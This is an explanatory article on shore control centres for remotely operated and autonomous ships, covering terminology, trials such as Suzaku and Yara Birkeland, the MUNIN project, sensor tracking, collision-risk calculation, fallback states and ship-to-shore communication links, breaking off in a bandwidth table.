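# Shore control centres and the wider system that operates remote and autonomous ships

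## What a shore control centre is and where the idea came from

A shore control centre is a place on land from which people monitor, direct and, when necessary, steer ships that sail with few crew or none. Software on these ships can follow a route and keep clear of other traffic, but people still have to look after the engine, deal with ports and pilots, and take over when the software cannot handle a situation. Moving those people ashore makes the ship part of a larger system, in which a communication link connects ship and shore.

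A trial of such an arrangement ran from 26 February to 1 March 2022 on the container ship Suzaku, which made a round trip of about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay. The 95-metre ship navigated itself through bay and coastal waters and handled its own berthing, according to NYK (2022), the Japanese shipping group whose subsidiary led the 30 companies behind the trial. Roughly 500 ships a day pass through Tokyo Bay. Ship Technology reported that the autonomous system was active for 99% of the 40 hours under way and made 107 collision-avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound leg. Staff in a centre in Chiba prefecture monitored the ship's equipment, the weather and the traffic, and could take control in an emergency. New Atlas reported that they took control for short stretches to check the remote steering and the link. The voyage is therefore good evidence that the parts worked together,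 but it reveals little about how people ashore cope with an unexpected call for help.

The ship carries the sensors, the machinery and the software that plans and steers. A communications link sends sensor data and alarms ashore, by satellite or through ground networks, and brings commands back. In the centre, operators watch the screens and have controls for steering the ship remotely. The company that runs the ship hires and trains people, writes the procedures and is responsible for the result. Pilots, port staff, people in distress and the vessel traffic service are outside the operation but have to deal with it. The vessel traffic service is a shore service that monitors and informs, and sometimes directs, all ships in a port or busy waterway.

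### The vocabulary

A shore control centre goes by several names. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* uses "remote operations centre", or ROC. This non-mandatory code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been in effect since 1 July 2026. *Ships and marine technology* (2022), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) better known as ISO/TS 23860, prefers "remote control centre" and lists "shore control centre" and "remote operations centre" as other names in use. The Japanese projects use "fleet operation centers". IMO and ISO require the site to be away from the ship but not necessarily on land, and ISO allows one centre to consist of several rooms in different places.

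IMO defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The preamble to the Code narrows this loose definition a little. To count as a MASS, a ship must use autonomous or remotely operated technology that supplements or replaces work the crew aboard would otherwise do; more automation alone is not enough. An autonomous navigation system can navigate such a ship without human intervention under specified conditions. A remote operator is a qualified person who operates some or all of the ship's functions from the centre. The master, who may be on board or ashore, commands the ship and is responsible for its safe operation.

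The words "under specified conditions" matter because a single system and the ship as a whole can have different limits. The operational design domain is the set of conditions within which a single system, such as collision avoidance, works as intended. The operational envelope is the set of conditions, capabilities and limits within which the whole ship is approved to operate. If fog obscures the view of the cameras that the collision-avoidance software depends on, the software is outside its design domain. The ship may still be inside its envelope, because ISO counts operation under human control as part of the envelope and an operator with a good radar picture may be able to carry on. If nobody can, the ship enters a predefined fallback state, such as holding position, in which the risk should remain tolerable.

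For most of a voyage, the remote operator exercises supervisory control, overseeing the automation and intervening when needed. Under direct control, the operator steers the ship or runs its machinery by hand from a distance. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) uses the terms remote supervision mode and remote control mode for the same pair. A takeover is the change from automated to human control. The operator may decide to take over after weighing information from the ship, or may stay on standby until the system requests it. Either way, the operator needs situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening around and inside the ship, understanding it, and projecting what comes next.

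ISO also calls the whole arrangement an "autonomous ship system" and uses "autonomous ship" for the vessel alone. The system includes the centre and the link, and can extend to port services and a tug on call in case the engine fails. It is a socio-technical system, in which people, organisation, procedures and technology produce a result together. An engineer assessing safety can take either the vessel or the system as the unit of analysis, and the answers may differ, because a ship with excellent software is still in danger if nobody ashore responds to its alarm.

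### How much the automation decides, and where the people are

Ships differ in how much of their decision-making is automated and, independently, in where the people operating them are. Discussions of "autonomous" or "unmanned" ships tend to conflate the two.

NYK (2020) tested a tug in Tokyo Bay that was steered remotely but was hardly autonomous, because a person still made the decisions. An operator in Nishinomiya, about 400 kilometres away, took it some 12 kilometres from the waters off Honmoku to those off Yokosuka, with a crew aboard. The operator judged the surroundings through the tug's cameras and sensors and drew up the route and the collision-avoidance plan. NYK (2020) also announced a second round of tests, on faults in the equipment and the communication link.

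The container ship Genbu entered regular service between Kobe and Tokyo on 30 January 2026. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) rates its navigation as equivalent to Level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, which means no human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The ship still has a crew. Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the consortium behind it, describes the concept in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) as an unmanned bridge with personnel on the vessel who are ready to intervene in dense traffic or when the system becomes unstable. He expects the system to replace one of the two people on each watch on a typical coastal cargo ship, which would cut six watchkeepers to three. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese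 Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) calls the same kind of navigation "crewless", which fairly describes the steering but misleadingly suggests that nobody is aboard.

In a 2023 demonstration for the European AUTOSHIP project, staff at a shore centre in Ålesund started, managed and monitored a voyage by the Norwegian cargo ship Eidsvaag Pioner. Kongsberg, which supplied the technology, reported that the ship sailed and docked autonomously in some stages and ran under remote control in others.

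An earlier IMO scheme put both questions on one ladder. *An Outlook on the Future Marine Traffic Management System for Autonomous Ships* (2022) sets out its four degrees:

- Degree one: automated processes and decision support, with seafarers aboard ready to take control.
- Degree two: remote control, with seafarers aboard.
- Degree three: remote control, with no seafarers aboard.
- Degree four: full autonomy.

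Moving from degree two to degree three removes the crew without changing the automation, while moving from three to four changes what makes the decisions. Genbu doesn't clearly fit any one degree, because its automation belongs near the top of the scale and its crew near the bottom. In the MASS Code, IMO instead uses "modes of operation", in which functions run autonomously or remotely, with or without people on board. DNV, a classification society (a body that inspects and certifies ships), also separates these matters, using one qualifier for the operation mode and another for the control location, as Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*.

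A single ship can have some functions handled from shore and others on board. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that three Norwegian ships already share a chief engineer based ashore, while their navigators remain aboard.

### Levels of control

An operator watching a ship can intervene in ways short of steering it by hand, and the ISO/TS 23860 vocabulary names four "operator control modes".

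- **Monitoring.** The operator follows the situation without influencing the processes the ship needs. Adjusting a camera or inspecting a trend in engine data falls under this heading.
- **Strategic control.** The operator issues instructions to the whole fleet, much as a master leaves standing orders on a conventional ship. A rule that every ship must slow down below a given visibility would be an example.
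- **Tactical control.** The operator changes the terms on which one ship's automation decides. He or she might increase the minimum distance at which the ship may pass others, or name a new port of destination, and leave the software to work out the manoeuvre or the route.
- **Direct control.** The operator sets a specific function or parameter, for instance by moving a waypoint that the software would otherwise have chosen, or by overriding which generator is on standby.

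ISO's definition of direct control includes moving a single waypoint as well as steering by hand. A delay of a few seconds is usually harmless when sending a new waypoint to a ship in open water, but it may not be when sending a rudder command to a ship in a narrow channel.

The modes describe what the operator does, regardless of where the operator sits, so they apply equally to a crew on the bridge. The mode can change during a voyage and can differ between functions at the same time. For example, an operator might only monitor the engine while exercising tactical control over the route.

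### MUNIN and its planned centre

MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a research project that the European Union funded from 2012 to 2015, developed in detail the idea of a centre that monitors unmanned merchant ships. A European research agenda of 2007 had already listed an autonomous ship among its goals, though it focused more on sensors and automation than on a ship without a crew. MUNIN's *Final Report Summary* describes an unmanned merchant ship as still "a fairly exotic idea" when the work began.

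The project used as its case study a dry bulk carrier of 50,000 to 75,000 deadweight tonnes, a type that makes long, uninterrupted ocean passages at low speed with undemanding cargo. Only the ocean passage would be unmanned. One crew would take the ship out of harbour and leave it at about the point where the pilot disembarks, and another would board at the end of the passage. While the ship was unmanned, a sensor module would keep lookout, an autonomous navigation system would follow the voyage plan and avoid collisions and bad weather, and a third system would run the engine room. The shore control centre would monitor the ship and all these systems.

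Porathe (2014), whose department at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg was responsible for MUNIN's shore control centre, described two extremes in *Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*. In the first, the company gives the ship a destination and an arrival time and hears from it only if there is a problem, which requires technology that can cope with practically anything. In the second, the bridge is recreated ashore, with video of the view from the wheelhouse and a hydraulic system that reproduces the ship's motion. Each ship would still need its own officer and lookout, and the operator would face delays on the link and a large satellite bill. MUNIN chose a design between the two, in which the ship operates by itself on most days and the centre can take over at several levels, from moving a waypoint to full control from a replica bridge.

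The project decided on a shore control centre before any research started, to keep the ship's software simpler. A ship entirely on its own would need extremely complex software to handle every eventuality. With people to fall back on, the software could leave the rare, very difficult cases to them. This is still the best short argument for having a centre, but it also means that the operators must handle the situations that the designers found too hard to automate.

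As designed, the centre would monitor 100 ships, six to an operator, with a "captain" and an "engineer" on hand for harder problems. MUNIN assumed that the technology would be mature and that unplanned help would be needed once per 1,000 hours. If that figure applies to each ship, an operator with six ships would receive an unplanned call about once every 167 hours, or roughly once every 20 eight-hour shifts, and the centre as a whole would receive one every ten hours. The centre would also have planned work, such as releasing a ship to autonomous operation and retrieving it afterwards.

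The figure of six was a design assumption. In 2014 Porathe still listed the number of ships per operator as unsettled, and when looking back in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe tied the figure to "relaxed conditions". The project built a prototype display for six ships and tested it with operators in simulators, but no unmanned bulk carrier ever sailed. MUNIN also estimated that the concept could cut the risk of collision and foundering about tenfold, mainly by eliminating fatigue, but this was a calculation for a hypothetical ship.

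The project also concluded that its own bulk carrier was an unlikely first candidate. Such ships normally have one large main engine with no backup, and they burn heavy fuel oil, which is awkward to manage with nobody aboard. The project named a small container shuttle, possibly battery-powered, as one of the likelier candidates. It would stay in national waters and close enough to shore for a high-capacity radio link.

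In 2017 the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara ordered a ship much like that, the Yara Birkeland, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland på jomfrurejse til Oslo*. The industry had already produced some bold visions by then. Porathe quotes an executive of DNV GL, as DNV was then called, who imagined crewless ships drifting with the ocean currents to save energy. The plan for the Yara Birkeland was more sober. Kongsberg announced when the tests began that the ship would be tested for two years and then certified as autonomous, with a centre in Horten to operate it. The ship made its first fully autonomous voyage under human supervision in March 2023, over 11 nautical miles. Yara reported afterwards that regulatory issues still kept three crew aboard. In a trial in February 2026, a technician ashore began overseeing the Yara Birkeland and two other ships, still with bridge teams on board,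 according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

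## What the ship senses and decides on its own

An autonomous navigation system repeats the same loop throughout the voyage. It detects nearby objects, estimates how each is moving, checks whether any will come too close, picks a manoeuvre if necessary, and sends orders to the rudder and engine. Weathernews, a forecasting company that took part in the Japanese trials, lists the functions of the system used in them in nearly the same order.

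The IMO's MASS Code divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. A ship may automate any of the four without the others. The system should not use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved it. It may deviate from the planned track within preset limits, for instance to pass a fishing boat, and should alert the master when conditions require a larger deviation.

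### The sensors and what each one misses

Radar times the echoes of radio pulses, and lidar does the same with laser light. AIS, the automatic identification system, receives the identity, position, course and speed that other ships broadcast by radio. Most details in the table come from a comparison in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026).

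| Sensor | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| X-band radar | Distance and bearing at long range, with enough detail for small boats and buoys | Faint objects among the echoes from waves; rain and snow weaken the signal |
| S-band radar | The same, and more robust in bad weather | Small objects, because its resolution is coarser |
| AIS | Name, position, course and speed, to within about 10 metres | Ships that carry no transmitter or have switched it off; movements between messages |
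| Daylight camera | Detailed images that identify the type of vessel | Most things in darkness, haze, heavy rain or glare; gives no direct measure of distance |
| Thermal camera | Shapes by their heat, including at night | Objects against a hot background or in heavy rain |
| Lidar | Three-dimensional shapes, with distances to about 2 centimetres | Anything beyond short range; rain, snow, haze and reflections off the water interfere |
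| Satellite positioning | The ship's own position and speed | Everything around the ship; jamming can block it and false signals can shift it |

Ships routinely rely on X-band radar in fog. Liu, Song and colleagues also write that it fails in poor visibility, but this is an overstatement, since their own comparison lists only rain and snow as weakening it.

AIS and satellite positioning can fail together. An AIS message carries a position from the sender's satellite receiver, so jamming in a busy strait can remove both the ship's own position and those of its neighbours. Radar does not depend on satellites, which makes it the natural cross-check. It is also the main way to detect vessels at long range when they do not broadcast AIS. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and larger cargo ships, but many small boats carry none.

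### From echoes to tracks

A radar image contains echoes from ships, waves, rain and land, and software has to decide which of them count as objects. It usually discards any echo weaker than a set threshold. A high threshold removes echoes from waves, but it also removes faint echoes from boats. A tracker then links the remaining detections from one sweep to the next and calculates course and speed from the change in position.

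Herrmann, García-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System*, measured this loss with an X-band radar on the shore of the Trondheim Fjord in March 2025. A 4.7-metre boat, low in the water and a poor reflector, approached the radar from about 9 kilometres away. A conventional tracker never found it with a high threshold, and with a low threshold found it along with many short-lived false tracks. The researchers' system tracks large ships in the usual way but searches the raw radar images for faint objects that move as a boat would. It picked up the small boat about two minutes earlier than the low-threshold tracker, when the boat was some 2 kilometres farther out. It processed each image in 1.06 seconds, and the radar produced one every 2.5 seconds, so it could run live. The recording covers only about ten minutes in a moderate wind, and a rough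 sea would be a harder test.

Sensors on land, such as radar, can also send data directly to ships. A fixed station can cover a harbour entrance that a headland hides from an approaching ship, and one station can supply several ships. The European AUTOSHIP project proposed supplementing onboard sensors with such stations to save money, according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. The ship then depends on a data link for part of its view, and the station also has blind spots.

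Land also makes detection harder. Its echoes are so strong that trackers usually mask out the shoreline, and the Trondheim mask also covered fixed objects such as buoys. Such a mask can hide a moored boat as well. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) describes how this could endanger an autonomous ferry nearing its dock. If a moored boat sets off into the ferry's path, the tracker ignores it until it has moved far enough from its berth. The paper proposes a more precise map of the shore that leaves out anything that can move.

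Cameras produce a different kind of false detection. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) reports a test at Ayia Napa marina in Cyprus in which software flagged anything that moved on the water. A second program rejected 44% of the 26,316 detections as waves, glints, foam and the like. The test also compared a camera and a lidar on shore as they followed one inflatable boat.

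### One picture from several sensors

Before the software can combine sensor data, it must identify which radar echo, AIS message and camera image belong to the same ship. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this and tests it on 135 minutes of recordings from a ship sailing off Zhoushan in eastern China.

NavEYE first pairs radar tracks with AIS tracks by comparing position, speed and course. It scales each difference by the error typical of that measurement, rejects pairs that are too far apart, and picks the set of pairs with the smallest total mismatch. It then averages the two positions in each pair, giving more weight to the source with the smaller expected error. The AIS position gets the weight σ²(radar) / (σ²(AIS) + σ²(radar)), where σ² is the error variance, and the radar position gets the rest. The radar variance grows with distance. Finally, it matches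 each combined track to a ship in the camera image by its bearing and by its height in the frame, since nearer ships appear lower down.

The researchers checked the positions against a satellite logger on a 62-metre ferry. The typical error was about 215 metres with radar alone, 87 with AIS alone and 70 with both. When the system matched tracks to camera images, it got 96.5% of the matches right in open water, 80.4% in ports and anchorages, and 74.9% in narrow channels, where ships often line up on nearly the same bearing. A wrong match gives a ship the name and speed of its neighbour. These percentages may somewhat overstate the system's accuracy, because the researchers set the matching thresholds separately for each type of water.

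The team also simulated the loss of a sensor. When AIS dropped out and the system switched directly to radar, the other ship's tracked position jumped by 210 metres. NavEYE reduced the jump to 23 metres by extending the old track in a straight line and blending it gradually into the radar track. However, the straight line will be wrong if the other ship turns at that moment.

Adding a sensor can even make tracking less accurate. Within 325 metres of the centre of the Ayia Napa test area, lidar alone had a typical error of 4.7 metres and the camera alone 19.5 metres. Simply combining them gave an error of 16.4 metres, because the camera's errors degraded the lidar's good measurements. A program that chose the more informative sensor at each instant reduced the error to 5.6 metres. The lidar was nearly useless farther out, and beyond 650 metres it never held the track, while the camera held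 it about 70% of the time. These results come from a single recorded trip by one boat.

Lloyd's Register, a classification society, ran a longer sea trial of a camera system from Orca AI, whose equipment also tracked traffic for the Suzaku in 2022, according to Marine Link. An assessor sailed for five days on a small container ship between Italy, Montenegro and Malta, covering 828 nautical miles and recording 739 targets in 98 observations. Workboat365's *LR and Orca AI advance validation of AI-enabled navigation systems* gives the precision (the share of detections that were real) as 94% and the recall (the share of real objects detected) as 98.6%. The article explains the 94% as 635 correct detections out of 739 targets, but that is 86%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or mislabelled. The assessors also compiled the list of real objects partly from Orca AI's own screen, together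 with radar, AIS and visual lookout, so an object that appeared in none of these sources would not count as a miss. The trial does suggest that cameras are useful alongside radar, since they picked up small and unlit boats that radar had failed to identify.

### Working out the risk of collision

Once the software has a track for each ship, it calculates how close that ship will come and when. Let r be the other ship's position relative to the own ship, and v its velocity relative to the own ship. If both hold course and speed, their distance after time t is |r + vt|. This is smallest at the time to closest point of approach (TCPA), and the distance at that moment is the distance at closest point of approach (DCPA):

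TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

DCPA = |r + v·TCPA|

Suppose the own ship is heading north at 10 knots. Another ship is 3 nautical miles east and 3 north of it, heading west at 12 knots. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second:

- r = (3, 3) nautical miles.
- v = (−12, 0) − (0, 10) = (−12, −10) knots.
- r·v = −36 − 30 = −66, and |v|² = 144 + 100 = 244.
- TCPA = 66/244 = 0.27 hours, or about 16 minutes.
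- DCPA = |(3 − 3.25, 3 − 2.70)| = |(−0.25, 0.30)|, or about 0.38 nautical miles.

The other ship will cross ahead and pass at about 700 metres, which is uncomfortably close in open water. A negative time to closest point of approach (TCPA) would mean the closest approach had already happened.

The result depends heavily on the other ship's course. If that ship is really heading 10 degrees south of west, the closest approach shrinks to less than 0.05 miles, about 90 metres. If it is heading 10 degrees north of west, the distance grows to 0.8 miles. An error of this size is realistic, because NavEYE's combined tracks were off by an average of 9.9 degrees for the ferry. The software can improve its estimate by watching for longer, but that leaves less time to act.

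### Choosing a manoeuvre

The international collision regulations (COLREG) determine which ships should give way. When two ships under power risk colliding, the rules classify the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking. *Staying on Spec* (2026) translates these categories into angles for a monitoring program. An approach from within 10 degrees either side of the bow is head-on, and one from farther round to the right is a crossing. In the example, the other ship lies 45 degrees to the right, so the own ship must give way and the other should hold its course and speed.

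The regulations require action "in ample time" and in keeping with good seamanship, but they do not specify how many minutes or degrees that means, so programmers have to choose the numbers. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) counts an encounter only once it has lasted a minimum time. The ship must then manoeuvre within a fixed period and resolve the danger within twice that period. Two systems can therefore turn at different moments even if both follow COLREG as their designers read it.

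A planner typically compares the outcomes of many courses and speeds. If the own ship in the example could turn 30 degrees to the right at once, it would pass 1.3 miles behind the other ship. The same turn to the left would gain almost nothing, with a closest approach of 0.45 miles, and would take it across the other ship's bow. Halving its speed would also work, with a closest approach of 1.6 miles. The planner also has to check for shallow water. It has to check for other traffic too, because the rules for these encounters cover only two ships at a time, and a right turn that clears one ship may lead towards a third. IMO therefore asks that an avoiding action should not create another intolerable risk.

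*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) describes experiments with two vessels that each predicted the other's response and revised their plans ten times a second. They completed every encounter without colliding or breaking the rules. When they met head-on, each vessel planned half of the avoiding manoeuvre and predicted that the other would do the rest. This prediction was correct because both ran the same planner, but it might be wrong if the other vessel had a distracted skipper. The crossing also took only 15 seconds, whereas a large ship can need minutes to turn or slow down.

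Evidence from full-size ships is less detailed. Japan's transport ministry requires tests of the sensors and avoidance planners before a ship can operate autonomously, and four ships had passed by 25 March 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). They include the Olympia Dream Seto, a ferry for up to 500 passengers that, according to NYK, sails among the islands and reefs of the busy Seto Inland Sea. Another, the Hokuren Maru No. 2, sails a route with dense fishing traffic and thick fog. These waters are demanding, and passing an official inspection is some evidence that the systems work, but the foundation's announcement gives no detection rates or passing distances, so outsiders cannot tell how wide the safety margins were.

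The chosen manoeuvre then goes to the control software, which converts a course and speed into rudder angles and propeller revolutions. The software compares the ship's actual movement with the plan and corrects for wind and current. If the ship turns more slowly than the planner assumed, the predicted passing distance will be wrong, however good the sensors are. When berthing, the software also controls side thrusters and has to work to much finer tolerances.

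### Watching the engine and the hull

The planner therefore needs data on what the machinery can deliver. Sensors in the engine room measure temperatures, pressures, vibration, fuel flow and electrical load, and software checks for values that are out of range or drifting. On Genbu, the automation covers the engine department as well as the bridge, and people ashore can monitor the engine, according to The Nippon Foundation. If an overheating bearing limits the engine to half power, the planner should stop proposing manoeuvres that need full power.

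The Code calls for equipment that detects faults in machinery and electrical systems, and for machinery that can cope with losing the link to shore. A separate system should continuously assess the ship's stability, warn of excessive motion and supply information on any flooding. Fire detection and confirmation should be independent, so a smoke detector might raise the alarm and a camera confirm it. Such sensors measure only what their designers thought to measure, so an empty engine room has no substitute for an engineer on rounds, who may smell fuel or hear a loose fitting before any reading changes.

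### Recognising the limits

Each automated system should be able to detect whether it is inside its operational design domain. Some limits are simple to check because the ship can compare measured wind or water depth with a fixed number. IMO's examples also include visibility, wave conditions and the number of ships within six nautical miles. Visibility is harder to check because a camera may detect nothing either in fog or when the sea is empty, so the software needs a second source to tell the two apart. If AIS and radar both place a ship one mile ahead and the camera shows nothing there, the camera is probably not working as intended.

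Limits can also depend on one another. Take a ship with two radars, whose operational envelope allows it to sail with one in clear weather but requires both in fog:

1. One radar fails on a clear day. The ship is in a **degraded state**, meaning a deviation from normal that could lead to a fallback state. It continues, and alerts people to the loss of its backup.
2. Fog comes down. With one radar the ship is now outside its envelope, and it enters a **fallback state**, for example holding position with its thrusters.
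3. The wind rises beyond what the thrusters can withstand. The fallback state no longer holds, and the ship or its operators activate a **contingency plan**, such as calling a tug and warning nearby traffic.

Neither the broken radar nor the fog would have stopped the ship by itself, so checking each limit separately is not enough. IMO also defines an unsafe state, in which a system is operating outside its envelope, has not reached a fallback state and could directly cause an accident. The Code is not entirely consistent about the term "fallback state", since its system design chapter uses it for continuing at reduced performance, which its operations chapter would call degraded.

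Designers also have to match the fallback state to the place. Stopping is usually safe in open water. If the nearest shoal is five miles away, a ship drifting towards it at one knot will take five hours to reach it, which leaves time to fix the problem or send help, and other ships have room to go round. In the middle of a channel 200 metres wide, a ship drifting towards the bank at the same speed would reach it in about three minutes. A stopped ship also loses most of its steering, because a rudder works only when water flows past it. Ships behind may have no room to pass. Continuing slowly to a wider stretch may be safer, provided that the ship can still steer and knows its position. Elsewhere it may have to anchor, and IMO wants the anchor to work automatically or remotely in fallback states and emergencies.

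The voyage plan therefore needs a suitable fallback for every stretch of the route, and the ship may have to start that fallback before it enters the channel. A fallback that relies on the thrusters won't work after a blackout. IMO asks for more than one independent fallback state where the risk assessment shows a need.

### What the ship sends ashore

A ship can report its own position and condition, the tracks of other vessels, a confidence level for each track, its intended route and next manoeuvre, and any alerts. It can also send camera video and, if the link has enough capacity, raw radar images. In a remote pilotage trial, NYK (2026) sent voyage plans ashore before the ship's passage, then live operational data and video during it. IMO asks operators to rank the data in advance, so that the most important items get through when capacity falls.

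Most of what the sensors record has to stay on board. One sweep of the Trondheim radar filled a grid of about 1.5 million cells, which a tracker reduces to a short list of ships. That list is far easier to send and read, but it omits everything below the detection threshold. If a ship with the high-threshold tracker had sent only its tracks, an operator ashore would have seen open water where the 4.7-metre boat was, with no sign that any data had been discarded.

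A list of tracks can also hide disagreement between sensors. If a vessel looks like a fishing boat on camera but is listed as a tug on AIS, the combined picture may show one vessel with one name. A smoothed track looks the same whether the last radar echo came two seconds ago or twenty, unless the ship also sends the age and source of each measurement. A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate, and it usually comes from the same software that made any mistake in the track. The operator can check the track against raw video, but not in fog or beyond the camera's range.

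IMO recommends that ships store their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the operation and the automated decisions. Investigators could then find a boat in the stored data even if the tracker had dropped it. During the voyage, the data help an operator only if the ship can send the relevant part on request and someone ashore has a reason to ask for it.

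## The communication link between ship and shore

The link is a chain of equipment that belongs to several companies, and a message can stall or disappear at any point along it. Rødseth and Kvamstad (2014), in *Evaluation of ship to shore communication links*, traced the chain for the MUNIN project. A radar track or camera image travels ashore in roughly these steps:

1. Software on the ship records the measurement, adds the time and encodes it. Video needs heavy compression, which takes time and can smear a small boat into the waves around it.
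2. The ship's own network carries the message to an antenna, where it may have to wait behind other data.
3. The antenna sends it to a satellite or a mobile phone mast. Rain, a mountainside or a dockside crane can weaken the signal, so that part of the message arrives damaged or not at all.
4. From the mast or the satellite's ground station, the internet carries it to the centre.
5. Computers in the centre decode it and update the display.

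When the shore control centre sends a command, the ship checks that it came from an authorised sender, passes it to the rudder or engine, and returns a confirmation. For a rudder order, the confirmation should include a reading from the rudder itself, because acknowledging the message proves only that a computer received it. If no confirmation arrives, the operator can't tell whether the command or the confirmation was lost. Resending "turn 10 degrees to the right" may then produce a 20-degree turn, whereas "steer 090 degrees" can be repeated safely. Commands also need an expiry time, so that the ship ignores a rudder order that has been in a queue for half a minute.

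Data damaged in transmission seldom appear on screen as wrong numbers, because the receiving computer checks each packet, or small block of data, and discards any that fail. TCP, the usual internet protocol, then makes the sender repeat the missing packet and holds back everything behind it until the repeat arrives, so the lost packet causes a delay. Rødseth and Kvamstad recommended a simpler protocol for urgent commands and for video, where a gap in the picture is better than a delay.

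### Delay and capacity, then and now

When MUNIN's engineers drew up their requirements in 2012, they expected to rely on geostationary satellites, which orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes 0.24 seconds to go up to the satellite and back down. *Optimizing Satellite Communication for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Monitoring* (Reitz et al., 2025) calls this the round-trip time, but it covers only a one-way message from ship to shore, and a command and its confirmation take twice as long.

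Newer networks such as Starlink use satellites in much lower orbits. In *FjordLink*, Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel (2025) measured Starlink and two 5G mobile networks from a research vessel in the Kiel Fjord in northern Germany over four months. The table compares their results for the moving vessel with MUNIN's assumptions, which are now outdated. Capacity is in megabits per second (Mbps) or kilobits per second (kbps).

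| | MUNIN's assumption, 2012 | Kiel Fjord measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite delay, there and back | About 600 milliseconds by geostationary satellite; about 1,200 by Iridium, an older low-orbit network | Starlink: median 46 milliseconds; slowest 1% above 82 |
| Mobile network delay, there and back | Much lower than by satellite | Medians of 38 and 41 milliseconds; slowest 1% above 450 and 1,376 |
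| Capacity from ship to shore | Up to 4 Mbps, with a 128 kbps backup | Starlink about 36 Mbps on average; 5G 41 and 49 |

The satellite link now has about nine times the capacity that MUNIN planned for and less than a tenth of the delay. Unexpectedly, satellite and 5G had nearly equal typical delays, but 5G's worst delays were much longer because its signal faded as the vessel moved away from the masts. If a centre sent ten commands a second over the poorer 5G network, on average one command every ten seconds would take more than 1.4 seconds for the round trip. The slow ones would probably cluster at the edge of coverage.

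A Starlink dish switches to a new satellite about every 15 seconds. When it does, the delay can jump briefly and the capacity can change. When Denizer and colleagues replayed one such increase in capacity in an emulator, two common methods of regulating the sending rate took almost ten seconds to use the extra capacity.

These measurements were taken near land and cover only the network, not the time a camera takes to encode an image or a screen takes to show it. For the open ocean, VesselFinder's *MOL Conducts Sea Trial of Starlink Satellite Communication Service Onboard Ocean-going Vessel* gives the Japanese shipowner's own figure, a connection up to 50 times faster than conventional systems.

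A wireless link is harder to maintain in a harbour than in a fjord because of the cranes, dry docks and crowds of phone users. Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel (2025), in *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, tested the link between a small vessel with four cameras and a remote control station. Over one provider's 5G network, a control request took 283 milliseconds on average and the reply took 51. Over another provider's LTE network (the generation before 5G), the request took 625 milliseconds and the reply 54. Both networks met the guideline of Bureau Veritas, a classification society, which allows one second for control and 2.5 seconds for video. MUNIN had proposed the same two limits in 2012.

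Both links would have met a limit on average delay, but the LTE link performed poorly. It lost between 15% and 24% of the video packets, depending on the camera, compared with 3% to 5% on 5G. When a second control station joined, the LTE connection dropped altogether, while the 5G connection kept working. It is unclear from the trial how much of the difference came from the technology, because the two providers also had their masts in different places.

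### How long the link is down

A link that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year, and how those hours are spread matters more than the total. If they were split into 30-second outages, there would be 5,256 a year, or about 14 a day. A ship at 12 knots would cover about 185 metres during each one, and most would make little difference while the ship steers itself in open water. If the link instead failed once for the full 44 hours, the ship would travel about 525 nautical miles before it was restored.

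A second link helps only if it fails at different times from the first. Two links that are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently would both be down for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each link's downtime has a cause that affects both, such as a fault in the ship's power supply, the figure rises to about four and a half hours.

MUNIN planned to pair a geostationary service with Iridium. The two use different radio frequencies, which helps because rain and sleet weaken the higher ones, while electrical disturbances in the upper atmosphere mostly affect the lower ones. Rødseth and Kvamstad considered trouble along the radio path the most likely problem, followed by faults in the ship's own equipment, and thought failures of satellites and ground stations unlikely. Geostationary links become unreliable beyond about 70 degrees of latitude, and mountains can block them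 in fjords much farther south.

Outage rates are harder to estimate than delays. Rødseth and Kvamstad cited American tests in which 7 of 359 Iridium connections in northern California, and 19 of 359 in Texas, failed at the start or within three minutes, but those tests are well over a decade old. The dropped LTE connection in the harbour trial is recent, but a single event is not enough to estimate a rate.

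### When six cameras no longer fit

The illustrative budget below uses MUNIN's estimates of 2 kbps for commands and confirmations, 32 kbps for telemetry (engine readings and other status data) and 75 kbps for radar images and tracks. Six cameras at 3 Mbps each bring the total to 18.1 Mbps, more than 99% of it video.

| Capacity from ship to shore | What fits |
|---|---|
| 36 Mbps | Everything |
| 10 Mbps | Commands, telemetry and radar; three cameras at full quality and two at the quality of a video call |
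| 4 Mbps | Commands, telemetry and radar; one camera at full quality and two at the quality of a video call |
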